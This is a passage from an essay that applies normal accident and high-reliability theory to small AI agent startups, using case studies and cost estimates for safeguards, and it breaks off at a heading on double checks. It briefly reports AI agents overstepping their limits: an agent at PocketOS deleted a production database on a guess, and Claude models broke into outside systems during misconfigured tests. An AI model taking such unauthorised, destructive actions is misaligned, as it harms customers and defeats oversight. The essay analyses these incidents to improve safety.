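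Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the chart predicts accidents. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in the most dangerous cell, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and commercial flying had a remarkably low accident rate. Mining, which Perrow placed in the loosely coupled half, has historically been very dangerous. In Perrow's defense, he was predicting system accidents, which are rare, and not accident rates in general. But this makes the theory hard to refute, since a long run without a system accident would be expected whether the theory is true or false. Perrow also admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some systems' coupling from how often they had accidents, which would make part of the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues propose classifying particular designs by their features rather than by industry. Someone could classify agent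 products this way before counting their accidents, using features like the five above.

Their most useful criticism for agent startups is that both Perrow and his opponents confuse reliability with safety. Perrow's definition of an accident requires something to fail, but the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed in 1999, was lost although all its parts worked to specification. Its legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded, as expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its designers had specified, and shut down the engines too early. PocketOS was similar in many respects, since it is hard to find a part that malfunctioned apart from the agent's bad guess. A startup that only asks which parts might break will miss accidents like this, so it also needs to ask how its parts could cause an accident together while working properly.

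### Choosing a place on the chart

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a system's place on Perrow's chart is largely a matter of design, which would make his conclusion less bleak. Engineers build complex, tightly coupled systems because these often do more and work more efficiently, but simpler and looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Perrow partly agrees. He writes that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have become less so. He also points out that some coupling is needless, since pools of spent fuel sit on top of nuclear reactors for no engineering reason. Storing backups inside the volume they protect seems to be another example of needless coupling.

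A small firm can therefore largely choose which cell its agent is in. It can give the agent a separate token for each task, keep production tokens off any machine where the agent works, and require a person's approval for anything irreversible. A founder can make these decisions in an afternoon or a week, without a committee. But a firm that runs on other companies' services can use only the controls they offer, as PocketOS found with Railway's tokens. A firm that sells agents controls the agent's tools, but it installs the agent among customers' files and tokens that it has never seen, so the same product may be in a different cell at every customer.

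The commercial cost of restricting an agent depends on what the agent does. Suppose an agent proposes 600 actions a day and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes three hours and 20 minutes a day, which would cancel much of the saving at a firm of ten. If only one action in 20 is irreversible and the person checks just those, it takes ten minutes. Restrictions therefore add little work for a coding agent that mostly edits files with saved versions, but a lot for an agent whose whole job is to pay invoices or answer customers. They may also reduce sales, because a buyer trying out two agents will notice within an hour if one keeps asking for permission, but may never learn which one would have deleted the database.

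Perrow describes the same trade-off in nuclear power. Canada's CANDU reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than the American design but far less efficient, and American utilities enlarged their design to an unsafe size to gain economies of scale. The three founders whose agent matches invoices to payments face a small version of this choice. If the agent is allowed to match invoices but not pay them, somebody can correct most of its mistakes on screen, but the founders will lose any customer who wants payments to go out overnight.

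## High-reliability theory: its claims and conditions

If the three founders let their agent send payments overnight, they move it towards the corner of Perrow's chart where he expected an accident eventually, however careful the operators were. In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that some organizations ran very dangerous systems for years with hardly any serious accidents, which seemed to contradict Perrow. Their work led to high-reliability theory, which attributes these records to practices that observers can identify and other organizations might therefore adopt.

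### The Berkeley fieldwork

Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin started the project, and the organizational psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that they had noticed a growing number of catastrophes with organizational causes, including Bhopal. They looked for organizations that could have failed as badly but had not, and studied those instead of the failures. They began with a one-day workshop aboard the aircraft carrier USS *Carl Vinson*, where managers from three very different organizations found they faced the same problems. There was little earlier research to base a questionnaire on, so the group mostly watched people work and talked to them.

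The original sites were the American air traffic control system, peacetime flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and the power generation and grid operations of the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), a California utility. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) reports that the group later added PG&E's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon.

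La Porte and Paula Consolini described the puzzle in a 1991 paper, which The Field Guide's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* summarizes. Organization theorists assumed that organizations learn mainly by trial and error. High-reliability organizations couldn't, because one major failure would do more harm than its lessons were worth, yet they were far more reliable than the theorists' models allowed. La Porte and Consolini offered no finished theory of their own and presented what they had seen as an anomaly for others to explain.

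They had seen that authority on a carrier shifted with the pace of work. On a quiet day, the senior person decided. When planes were landing in quick succession, a junior specialist could direct a superior, and in an emergency everyone followed a rehearsed script. Perrow had thought it perhaps impossible for an organization to combine central and local control, but the carriers seemed to manage it by switching between them. A startup could do something similar by having the founder decide what to release on an ordinary day and the engineer who knows the database give the orders during an outage, including to the founder.

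The carriers also duplicated people and equipment on a scale that few businesses would pay for. At least three people, overseen by a senior officer, controlled the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing plane. Roberts counted twenty kinds of communication device on board, from radios to phones powered by the speaker's voice.

### Five habits

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld tried to explain what people at such places do from moment to moment to stop small errors from growing, and named five habits. *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe's book for managers, illustrates these habits with an organization that mostly lacked them. In May 2000 a crew set out to burn 300 acres at Cerro Grande in New Mexico to leave less fuel for future wildfires. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes, and did $1 billion in damage.

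The first habit is preoccupation with failure, which means treating any small lapse as a sign that something larger may be wrong. Four deliberate burns nearby had escaped in the two weeks before Cerro Grande. On the first night, the crew couldn't put out the inner edge of their opening line of fire, and the burn boss, who was in charge, let it burn. Organizations with this habit actively seek reports of such problems. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, mentions an engineer whose employer sent champagne after the engineer admitted a costly error, and a sailor who received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, which grounded every aircraft on the ship. A founder could reward such reports at little expense.

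The second habit, reluctance to simplify, means distrusting categories that make a new situation look familiar. The burn boss at Cerro Grande rated the difficulty of the burn by scoring its features 1, 2 or 3 and adding up the scores. He should have scored them 1, 3 or 5, but the scale posted online was wrong and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. His total put the burn at low to moderate difficulty. The correct scale would have put it at moderate to high, which would have required more people and possibly a different burn boss, since he wasn't qualified to run a highly complex burn. At PocketOS, the label "staging" similarly made the agent's task look harmless.

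Sensitivity to operations means knowing what the system is doing now, rather than what the plan says it should be doing. The planners at Cerro Grande had finished their ratings weeks earlier, and nobody redid them on the day. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes the habit as a small group constantly checking whether a system's behavior follows from its known inputs or from something else. In a startup, that could be one engineer who reads what the agents did that morning and asks about anything odd.

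These three habits help people anticipate trouble, and the other two help them contain it. Commitment to resilience means building the skills and spare capacity to recover from surprises. Around midnight at Cerro Grande, the burn boss sent most of his exhausted crew down the mountain, leaving six people to hold the fire. At three in the morning he asked for twenty more. A helicopter came at half past ten without its water bucket, the twenty arrived at eleven, and by one o'clock the fire had escaped. Crane showed some resilience when he improvised a way to rebuild bookings from payment records, but a backup he had practised restoring would have helped more.

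The last habit, deference to expertise, means letting whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. The 1999 paper called it "underspecification of structures"; the plainer name came later. The burn boss could see the fire, but the dispatcher he phoned would not order a crew until a supervisor came in at seven. Federal staff then argued about who would pay. Agents complicate this habit because their text is as fluent when it rests on a guess as when it is right. PocketOS's agent was closest to the credential mismatch, but it was a poor choice to decide what to do about it.

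Cerro Grande illustrates the theory well but is weak evidence for it, because anyone who knows that a fire escaped can find warning signs in its history, and many burns with the same signs may have ended without trouble. The case does show that the habits are specific enough for someone to check whether a crew has them, which INSAG-4's definition of safety culture is not.

### A strong claim and a weak one

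People who cite high-reliability theory may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that an organization can run a hazardous system with almost no serious failures. *High reliability organizations*, an essay on the theory, quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's version of it, that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". The weak claim is that the five habits make any organization safer. Weick and Sutcliffe come close to this in *Managing the Unexpected*, an article with the same title as their book, when they write that ordinary companies can learn a great deal from aircraft carriers and nuclear plants.

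Bourrier recounts that the Berkeley founders of high-reliability theory had no interest in giving recommendations, and Rochlin wrote that they were not there to make things work better. They thought managers could take up their findings if they wanted to.

Supporting the strong claim takes a long record, which a startup doesn't have. Suppose a firm averages three serious accidents every two years, at random times. It still has about a 5% chance of having none in two years, so a clean record over that period rules out very little. Air traffic controllers handle so many flights that a good year is much stronger evidence of their reliability.

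To support the weak claim, a study would have to compare similar organizations with and without the habits, or one organization before and after it adopted them. The Berkeley studies made neither comparison. Reason's account of error reporting at British Airways is closer to this kind of evidence, but it covers only one of the habits, at an airline with regulators and decades of practice.

### What the original sites had

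The sites shared several conditions that had little to do with anyone's habits.

| Condition | At the original sites | At an agent startup |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate not to fail | Yes. The public would not tolerate a major failure. | Rarely. Most customers put up with some failures. |
| Generous funds | Mostly. Taxpayers or a utility's customers paid for spare people and equipment. | No. |
| Stable technology | Yes. Major changes were decades apart. | No. |
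| Long training | Yes, and it never stopped. | Partly. Founders know their own code but not the model. |
| Outside watchers | Yes. Regulators and the public noticed lapses quickly. | Partly. Customers notice outages but not near misses. |

The mandate came first historically because the group used it to choose its cases. Under Rochlin's 1993 criteria, which Roberts reproduces, an organization must be reliable to be allowed to keep operating, can't easily trade safety for capacity, and faces criticism almost at once for any decline. It must also keep delivering its service, so it can't become safe by doing less. Few agent startups meet these criteria. PocketOS and Railway, for example, both kept operating after the deletion. A startup whose agent handles medical records or moves money may have a stricter mandate, but only for that part of its work.

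These organizations could also honour their safety mandate easily. Leveson and colleagues point out that for air traffic controllers and firefighters, safety is the organization's purpose, or almost. An aircraft carrier's commanders can cancel peacetime flights in bad weather without major consequences, though in wartime they have to weigh safety against the aims of the campaign. A startup exists to sell something, so its founder has to weigh safety against sales every week.

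Money is harder to document, but the duplicated crews and equipment suggest there was plenty of it. The Navy and the air traffic controllers didn't have to make a profit. PG&E did, but it sold a service its customers could hardly do without.

High-reliability organizations and AI agent startups differ most in stability. Leveson and colleagues observed in 2009 that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, and that aircraft carriers had changed in only a few major ways in nearly 75. That gave people time to learn. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Nobody knows a language model that well, including the people who trained it, and a startup that uses another company's model may have to adapt to a new version several times a year.

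Constant training made up for some of the experience that individual sailors lacked. The carriers performed well with young crews and high turnover, so long experience can't have been essential for each sailor. A startup's equivalent of a carrier's drills would be to rehearse what to do when an agent deletes something, which takes an afternoon.

A startup therefore meets two of the five conditions in part and none in full. Dietterich argues that nobody should deploy AI for high-risk uses where the surrounding organization can't become highly reliable. His example is face recognition, which South Wales Police used at 15 public events, getting 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches. Officers with time to check each alarm might cope with that, he argues, but an officer with a body camera facing someone who may be armed could not. By the same reasoning, a firm of ten should not let an agent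 run anything where a mistake could kill someone. Dietterich's rule doesn't settle what the firm should do about databases and invoices, where mistakes are serious but usually survivable.

A firm might come closer to the strong claim by limiting it to fewer kinds of failure. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program covers only the risk that a submarine floods and can't recover. Leveson and colleagues report that in 45 years the Navy lost no submarine in the program to a failure of the hull's integrity, though it had losses in other areas of submarine safety. They warn against copying the program elsewhere, because the Navy has strict command and no competitors. Even so, a startup could choose one outcome to prevent, such as the permanent loss of a customer's data, and refuse to compromise on it for any other goal. A firm of ten could plausibly keep that promise, though it could not keep a broader one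 that nothing serious will ever go wrong.

### Layers of people at F-Secure

The original sites were very different from software companies, so a case from a software company is more useful here than another from a power station. In *Flexibility vs. Structure*, Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen studied F-Secure, a Finnish company that protects computers from malware. It was not a startup, since by 2014 it had been in business for 25 years and had about 940 employees in 20 offices.

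F-Secure's customers sent it around 200,000 samples of malicious software a day, far too many for people to inspect. Ten years earlier, its staff had processed most samples by hand. By the time of the study, a program with a large set of rules examined every sample first and passed the small share it couldn't settle to a team in Kuala Lumpur, which worked in three eight-hour shifts. The team passed the hardest cases to senior experts in the same office, who could pass them on to Helsinki.

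Besides handling leftover cases, the analysts updated the system's rules. When one found a new kind of virus, they wrote what they had learned directly into a new rule, tested it and put it to use, often within hours. They also released some changes gradually to check that the changes worked as intended. The staff assumed that the system was always failing somewhere. At any time they were working on one to ten families of viruses that it detected poorly, and they expected that there were others they didn't yet know about. Salovaara and colleagues saw preoccupation with failure in these practices, along with most of the other habits.

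They did not observe sensitivity to operations. Software handled everything that happened in real time, and people studied the results afterwards. This may be the most relevant finding for agent startups, whose agents also act faster than anyone can watch. It suggests that people can concentrate on designing, checking and correcting the automation instead of following each action. But an engineer can't read a language model the way a person at F-Secure could read the rules, and often the comments beside them, to see why the software had blocked a file.

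The study has limits as evidence for either claim. It rests on ten interviews, and later in them the researchers showed people the five habits and asked for their views, which made the habits easier to find. F-Secure had a reputation for reliability, but the researchers didn't measure how reliable it was. The company also sometimes let customers visit popular sites that it couldn't fully check, because blocking a bank's website would have been worse. This seems sensible, but Rochlin's criteria exclude this kind of trade-off.

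A small startup can copy the layers of safeguards, but it can't staff them around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees, which is nearly half of a ten-person firm. Instead, the startup could have software hold any action that matches no known pattern until someone is awake to review it. For most invoices, a few hours' delay does no harm.

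### Objections and replies

Critics object that the group chose its cases for their success, and Roberts concedes that most research in the field still does this. If every organization in a study is safe, nobody can tell whether unsafe ones have the same habits. Bourrier replies in effect that the choice was deliberate, since the group never meant to test a large sample. This is a fair defence of the strong claim, because a few real cases are enough to show that something can happen. But it doesn't help a founder decide which of the carriers' practices to copy, since the studies can't separate the practices that contributed to safety from those that were merely present. Roberts suspects that some were leftovers, and tells a probably apocryphal story about a gun crew in which one soldier always stood aside with a clenched fist, because soldiers in that position had once held the horses.

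The group also studied only parts of organizations, such as a carrier's flight operations, and Roberts accepts that the researchers may have precisely solved the wrong problem. PG&E's power operations had impressed them, but one of the company's gas pipelines later exploded in San Bruno, California. A startup could likewise mishandle its customers' email even if it is very careful with its database.

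Bourrier complains that the label "high-reliability organization" has been stretched. It originally applied only to organizations that society demanded operate without failure, and the group never counted NASA as one. Later writers applied it to any organization whose work carried some risk, then to hospitals trying to reduce their errors, and companies began to want it for their public image. Rochlin had worried about this from the start and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been a better term. The misuse doesn't refute the theory, but it means that a startup calling itself a high-reliability organization has told its customers nothing they can check.

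The most damaging objection comes from Leveson and colleagues, who argue that the sites were less complex and less tightly coupled than the researchers believed. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors that hardly interact, and they keep planes far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers in peacetime could delay or divert their planes. If Leveson and colleagues are right, the sites' good records don't contradict Perrow, because he never predicted system accidents there.

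The Field Guide reports a reply from Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, who argued that mindful people loosen tight coupling by interrupting and redirecting a process, and also come to understand complexity better. Their argument has some merit, since somebody has to maintain the gap between planes. But it matters whether the gap or the mindfulness came first. If safety comes mostly from the gap, a startup that adopts the attitudes but leaves an all-powerful token in a file will be no safer, whereas one that limits what the token can do will be safer even when nobody is paying attention. PocketOS's experience favours limiting the token first.

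Perrow also accused the researchers, who had spent a lot of time with the people they studied, of getting too close to judge them. But Perrow and Sagan worked mainly from documents, many of them written after something had gone wrong, and such documents leave out the ordinary days when someone prevented an accident.

### Four points of disagreement

La Porte thought his group's work followed on from Perrow's and did not compete with it, but Perrow disagreed. Sagan set the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a book about accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. Leveson and colleagues remark that a reader could take those near misses as proof of either luck or good defences. Sagan's comparison is more useful for judging startups than his cases are, and it identifies four main disagreements between the theories.

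| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of safety | Leaders can put safety first and get everyone else to do so. | Safety competes with other goals and often loses. |
| Redundancy | Backups and independent checks make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts. | Backups add complexity, hide faults and encourage people to take risks. |
| Culture and decentralized authority | A shared culture lets the people nearest a problem act quickly and well. | Complex systems need local control and tightly coupled ones need central control, and no culture can supply both. |
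| Learning | Organizations learn from accidents, near misses and simulations. | Blame and poor reporting distort the lessons. |

These points are worth testing on agent startups because the theories make different predictions about each, and an outsider could observe the difference. High-reliability theory predicts that a founder who puts safety first will still do so in a bad quarter, while normal accident theory predicts that the priority will slip when money runs short. High-reliability theory also predicts that a second check on an agent will catch mistakes the first one missed, but under normal accident theory, people will watch the agent less closely once they know that something else is checking it.

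A single accident is unlikely to settle any of the four. The PocketOS accident supports both columns on redundancy, since one set of backups was lost with the database and another copy survived.

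## Putting safety first when money and time are short

The first of these disagreements, over whether leaders can keep safety ahead of other goals, matters most to a startup when money and time run short. The closest evidence comes from researchers who worked in small software companies or interviewed the people running them. Most of it is about software quality rather than safety, and most of it predates AI agents. It is still relevant because startups that cut quality skip work such as testing and review, which is largely the same work that would catch a dangerous agent.

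Watching people work is better evidence of whether a startup puts safety first than asking them about it. *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts* (Dittrich, Sharp and de Souza, 2024) warns that interview accounts are "partial and rationalised", and that people may leave out practices they consider informal or not accepted. Founders also know which answer is expected when they are asked whether safety comes first. But observation takes months, so there are few such studies and each covers only one or two firms.

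### How a firm of seven used its testing time

For *‘Good’ Organisational Reasons for ‘Bad’ Software Testing* (2007), Martin, Rooksby and colleagues spent 30 days between July 2005 and April 2006 observing a company they call W1REsys. It relied on venture capital and had seven full-time staff, four of them programmers. Its product let business customers write an application once and run it on many kinds of phone and pocket computer.

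The programmers knew the textbook methods and used some of them. Whenever they added new code, they re-ran their automated tests of the individual pieces, and the researchers thought the code was reasonably well tested. But the team tested whether the pieces worked together only in the time left between finishing the code and the release date, and late programming shortened that time. They listed things to test on a whiteboard and decided what would count as a pass as they went along. An urgent repair for a major customer could pull people away from this testing altogether.

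In one release the team added a way to connect to other companies' web services, which no customer had specifically requested. A programmer tested it on a pocket computer and then on a phone, which he got working near the end of the testing period. He thought it might be six months before any customer used the feature, but his tests also served as a demonstration for customers. This was a sensible use of his time, since nobody could predict what customers would build and the firm could fix faults as they turned up. With an agent that can make payments, waiting for faults to turn up could mean that a customer discovers one by losing money.

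The team treated its message server, which sends messages to customers' devices, differently. The old server ran for a couple of days before running short of memory. Gordon, who managed customer relationships, reminded the programmers that he had been getting phone calls at six in the morning the year before, and said that "scarier customers" were coming. Seven months later they rebuilt it. Gordon had guessed that the job would take three or four weeks. The release took three months, including three weeks of testing, while releases usually took six to eight weeks. When the team simulated 10,000 messages, the server refused 15 connections, and then a single failed message stopped the whole queue. They changed the code to move failed messages to the back of the queue so that the others could go through.

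W1REsys put reliability ahead of speed, but it did so after a history of complaints and when it had the prospect of larger customers. Martin and colleagues say that the firm's priority was survival, which meant getting cash from customers and then keeping them happy. *Testing in the Wild*, which draws on four projects, also describes people fitting their testing to what the organization and the market demand. This mostly supports normal accident theory, though reliability did take priority when customers would notice a failure. They are unlikely to complain about a less visible problem, such as a token with too many permissions.

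### What investors want

The W1REsys study shows much more of the company's customers than of its investors. The best account of investors' influence is *Behind the Startup* by the sociologist Shestakofsky (2024), who spent 19 months inside a San Francisco company he calls AllDone. Penn Today's *‘Behind the Startup’ looks at venture capital and inequality* dates his fieldwork from February 2012 to August 2013. AllDone ran a website that connected people with local plumbers, music teachers and wedding photographers. It had about 20 full-time staff in San Francisco and 200 contractors in the Philippines and around Las Vegas. Shestakofsky began as an intern and ended up managing customer support.

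Shestakofsky writes that he found engineers choosing projects with investors' preferences in mind, but no toxic leaders. He told Au (2024), in *Q&A with Benjamin Shestakofsky, author of Behind the Startup*, that venture capitalists expect nine out of ten of their startups to fail, so they need the tenth to grow enormously. One firm's first $585,000 in Airbnb turned into more than $4 billion. In another interview, UC Press' *Q&A with Benjamin Shestakofsky, author of Behind the Startup*, he calls an efficiently run business "at best, a distant goal" for such companies.

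To raise its next round of funding, AllDone had to show that it could make a profit. It stopped charging sellers a flat monthly fee and began charging them for each contact with a possible buyer, which could cost some of them ten times as much. Ten support agents in Las Vegas, all low-paid women working from home, had to phone the sellers and explain the change. They took abuse for eight hours a day, and all of them cried at some point. Revenue rose, and AllDone got the funding.

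The harm came from a deliberate decision rather than an accident, and it was to people's incomes and nerves. But the case matters for safety because the engineers saw users as numbers on a spreadsheet, while the agents who heard about the damage had no power to stop it. Shestakofsky had a little more power and could warn workers about website changes without permission, but executives mostly ignored his requests for better pay and conditions. A manager at an agent startup might similarly be able to add a safeguard that costs nothing but fail to get one that needs a budget.

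A simplified calculation shows why investors might resist some safety measures and welcome others. Suppose a startup has a 10% chance of returning 100 times an investor's money and otherwise returns nothing. Separately, there is a 5% chance that an agent accident destroys the company first. The expected return is 0.95 × 0.10 × 100, or 9.5 times the investment. Now suppose a safety measure cuts the chance of an accident to 1% but slows growth, lowering the chance of success to 9%. The expected return falls to 0.99 × 0.09 × 100, or 8.9. The investor is better off without the measure, even though it would spare customers four-fifths of the risk. If the measure lowered the chance of success only to 9.8%, the expected return would be 9.7, and the investor should want it. The numbers are invented, but investors can lose only what they invested, and customers' losses from an accident are not limited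 to that amount.

Founders may not share their investors' priorities. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American AI startups. Many of them valued scientific rigour, but said that the investors and clients they depended on either couldn't recognise it or cared more about business. So they marketed their products with hype they privately disliked, while trying to stay rigorous in their own work. The firm with the policy binder, by contrast, wrote careful documents but was careless in practice. If the entrepreneurs described themselves accurately, the problem at these startups is more that nobody pays founders for rigour than that founders don't care about it. But they may have been flattering themselves, and interviews can't settle that.

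### What startups skip and what they keep

*Software Development in Startup Companies* (Giardino, Paternoster and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of how a shortage of time and people changes the work. The researchers interviewed the chief executive or chief technology officer of 13 startups in six countries, for about an hour each. The firms had between 3 and 20 employees, and nearly all had started between 2009 and 2012.

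Speed is central to the researchers' Greenfield Startup Model. A startup short of time, staff and expertise builds only a few features and releases them as soon as it can. To do that, it skips most documentation, design work and automated testing. These shortcuts build up technical debt, which is the extra work they will require later. If the company survives and grows, it has to slow down and reduce some of that debt. One interviewee, whose firm released new code 5 to 20 times a day, said that no aspect of quality mattered as much as speed. Another recalled that investors wanted to see features while engineers wanted to improve them, and that getting to market took priority.

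This is not necessarily bad management, because most startups fail, and one that fails never has to fix its technical debt. An interviewee who was rewriting his early code found this "really painful" but didn't regret the shortcuts. *Scaling ML Products At Startups* (2023), a guide by practitioners, says that "startups are financed by technical debt" and that it can be reasonable to rely on customer complaints to find problems. The argument holds as long as the startup itself bears the consequences later. But when the shortcut is a token with unrestricted permissions, customers may suffer, possibly before the startup does, as the car rental companies did when PocketOS lost their bookings.

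Giardino and colleagues also found that engineers wrote a reasonable number of automated tests for parts of a product that could lose data or do severe damage, even at firms that otherwise tested very little. This is the most encouraging result for high-reliability theory in any of these studies. It suggests that a startup can protect a few things it refuses to lose, much as the US Navy does with its submarines' hulls. But the engineers have to know which parts are dangerous. Crane probably cared about his database as much as any of these founders did, but he didn't know that a token for managing web domains could delete it.

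It is less clear how common the neglect is. *Analysis of Software Engineering Practices in General Software and Machine Learning Startups* (2023), a review of earlier research, reports that quality assurance is largely absent in most startups. Souza, Cico and Machado (2021) found less neglect in *A Survey on Software Engineering Practices in Brazilian Startups*, which collected answers from 140 developers in late 2020. In that survey, 69% reported automated tests and only 8% reported no testing. These percentages are rough because they seem to describe 26 startups rather than 140 people, and they don't show what the tests covered. Developers at growing firms told Souza and colleagues that they could have adopted better practices earlier. A respondent in *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* (2023) explained that testing gets forgotten because everyone at a small company has several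 jobs.

Founders' attention is scarce too. In *From MVPs to pivots*, Khanna, Nguyen-Duc and Wang (2018) studied two startups they belonged to, an education platform in Italy and a local news service in Norway. Using 16 planned observation sessions, seven interviews, and diaries, project plans and other records, they listed each startup's business assumptions and the early versions of the product that tested them. The Italian firm had seven assumptions, all about what its users needed or would like, while the Norwegian firm had 14, mostly about its business objectives.

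The researchers were looking for business assumptions, so we can conclude little from their finding none about harm. They mainly found that the founders learned, but not systematically. The founders never tested some of their assumptions, and they built some versions of the product that tested none. If founders are this haphazard about testing whether anyone wants their product, they seem unlikely to be more methodical about testing whether their backups work.

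### More say, fewer resources

At a small AI company, the person who notices a problem can usually do something about it, which is often not true at a large one. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, six of them at the startups with the fewest resources, generally those with under 15 staff. Individuals in the organizations studied generally had more power to make decisions than earlier studies had found at large technology companies, but the organizations had fewer resources and less developed processes for assessing bias. Biased predictions differ from agent accidents, but in both cases the harm falls on people outside the firm and is easy to miss unless somebody looks for it.

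Most of the interviewees were worried about bias, and one called it the "biggest business concern" for companies using machine learning. Their methods for finding it were weak, partly because better ones cost money. A startup that analysed videos of dogs knew that retraining its model on new data could make the model worse in unpredictable ways. A richer company would have trained the model several times and released the best version. The startup couldn't afford to, so it avoided adding new kinds of data until it had to. That made its product more consistent, but delaying new data can also leave a bias in place for longer when a product is already on sale.

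Five interviewees relied on users to catch their product's mistakes. Hopkins and Booth found this troubling, because people tend to defer to a model's prediction even when they would have done better alone. A well-funded pet care company had designers working on how to show users that a prediction was uncertain. A small healthcare startup explained its confidence scores to new users and considered its blind spots low risk, since a mistake would mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 or $60. Hopkins and Booth point out that the patient might not consider this low risk.

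In a firm of ten, an engineer may well have the authority to stop a release but not the time to find out whether they should. A founder can easily grant that authority, but finding out what an agent does in unusual cases takes days of work, and the firm has usually promised those days to a customer.

Wider research on responsible AI has similar findings, though it isn't specifically about small firms. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Practitioners had become more aware of the risks, and the work had become more routine, but they still lacked training and support from their organizations. Because 106 of the studies relied mainly on interviews and only two included controlled experiments, the research is fairly good evidence of what practitioners say they lack, but poor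 evidence of how much harm better training and support would prevent.

### Whether scarcity is to blame

Two studies of older industries suggest that financial strain makes an organization's safety record worse. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that among 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates at American companies rose with debt and after cash flow fell, and dropped after cash flow improved. Because the second study looks at injury rates after changes in cash flow, it is more convincing than a simple comparison of rich and poor companies, which might differ in many other ways.

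These results may not carry over to agent startups. An airline under strain can cut maintenance and training it already pays for, but a young startup may have no safety spending to cut. Money also has a different effect when it comes from venture capitalists, because they demand faster growth. A startup that has just raised $10 million could be in more of a hurry than it was the month before.

A shortage of time affects software more directly. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity but lower quality under time pressure. Such pressure is tempting partly because the extra output is visible at once, while the faults turn up later. Experience may soften the effect. In a study of accountants cited in the review, professionals did better under time pressure while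 students did worse. One of Giardino and colleagues' interviewees recommended that startups hire young generalists who learn quickly, but these hires may be closer in experience to the students.

Kuutila and colleagues also conclude that time pressure usually comes from errors in estimating how much work a project needs. More money doesn't prevent this, and large companies are evidently prone to it too. *Why Good Developers Write Bad Code* describes organizational pressures that damaged software quality in a project at a large telecommunications company, where Lavallée and Robillard observed weekly status meetings for ten months.

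Well-funded AI laboratories have also had agent accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic had far more money than PocketOS, and it still gave a piece of software access that nobody had intended. This doesn't show that small firms are just as safe, because large laboratories run many more agents, including in tests designed to be dangerous, and have staff who can investigate incidents and publish the results. A firm of ten might not even notice an incident. But a lack of resources can't fully explain such failures, and a founder who puts off safety until after the next funding round is probably wrong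 to expect the money to fix the problem.

### What a small team can afford

In these studies, small firms protected quality when doing so took little money or time, or when a failure would obviously lose them customers. A founder who wants a safeguard to survive a bad quarter should therefore look at how much money and time it takes. The table gives rough estimates for a firm of ten people who each work 1,800 hours a year.

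| Measure | Hours a year | Share of the firm's time |
|---|---|---|
| Replace broad tokens with narrow ones and review them every quarter | 40 | 0.2% |
| Restore a backup every month, at three hours a time | 36 | 0.2% |
| Have an engineer read agent logs for half an hour each working day | 125 | 0.7% |
| Check 600 agent actions each working day, at 20 seconds each | 830 | 4.6% |
| Employ a full-time safety engineer | 1,800 | 10% |
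| Keep somebody on duty at all hours | 8,760 | 49% |

The cheap safety measures are mostly done once or on a schedule, such as removing one of the agent's permissions or practising how to recover from a failure. They cost about the same whether the agent takes a hundred actions a day or a hundred thousand. Measures that need a person's attention each time the agent acts become more expensive as the product gets more use, so the firm will be most tempted to drop them when the agent is doing the most.

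Thorough testing takes a moderate amount of work. If all four programmers at W1REsys worked on the message server for the full three weeks of testing, they spent about 430 hours on it. A firm of ten could do this once for the part of its product that could do the most damage, but not for every release.

Dittrich and colleagues mention a research project, Motivating Jenny, that offers free packs of material for improving a team's security culture. People have downloaded the packs thousands of times, although downloads don't show whether anybody's habits changed. Most small teams can't examine the underlying model. One of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees stopped using other companies' models because they were hard to inspect when something went wrong, but an agent startup that did this would usually have no product.

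The table also leaves out what may be the largest cost, turning down business. Suppose a customer who brings in a fifth of the firm's revenue wants the agent to send payments overnight unchecked. If revenue roughly covers wages, refusing costs as much as two of the ten salaries, or about 100 times as much as restoring a backup every month. A founder who refuses anyway has put safety first as high-reliability theory means it. In the nearest example from these studies, Hopkins and Booth describe two language-learning startups that limited what their products did to reduce risk, which may have reduced user engagement. However, the startups were mainly worried that poor translations would drive users away.

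## Whether extra checks make an agent safer

A founder who can't afford to refuse the customer asking for unchecked overnight payments might offer, as a compromise, to have a second AI model review each payment before it goes out. The two theories disagree about whether this check makes the agent safer. How much it helps depends mainly on whether the second model makes the same mistakes as the agent.

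### Two checks that each miss 1%

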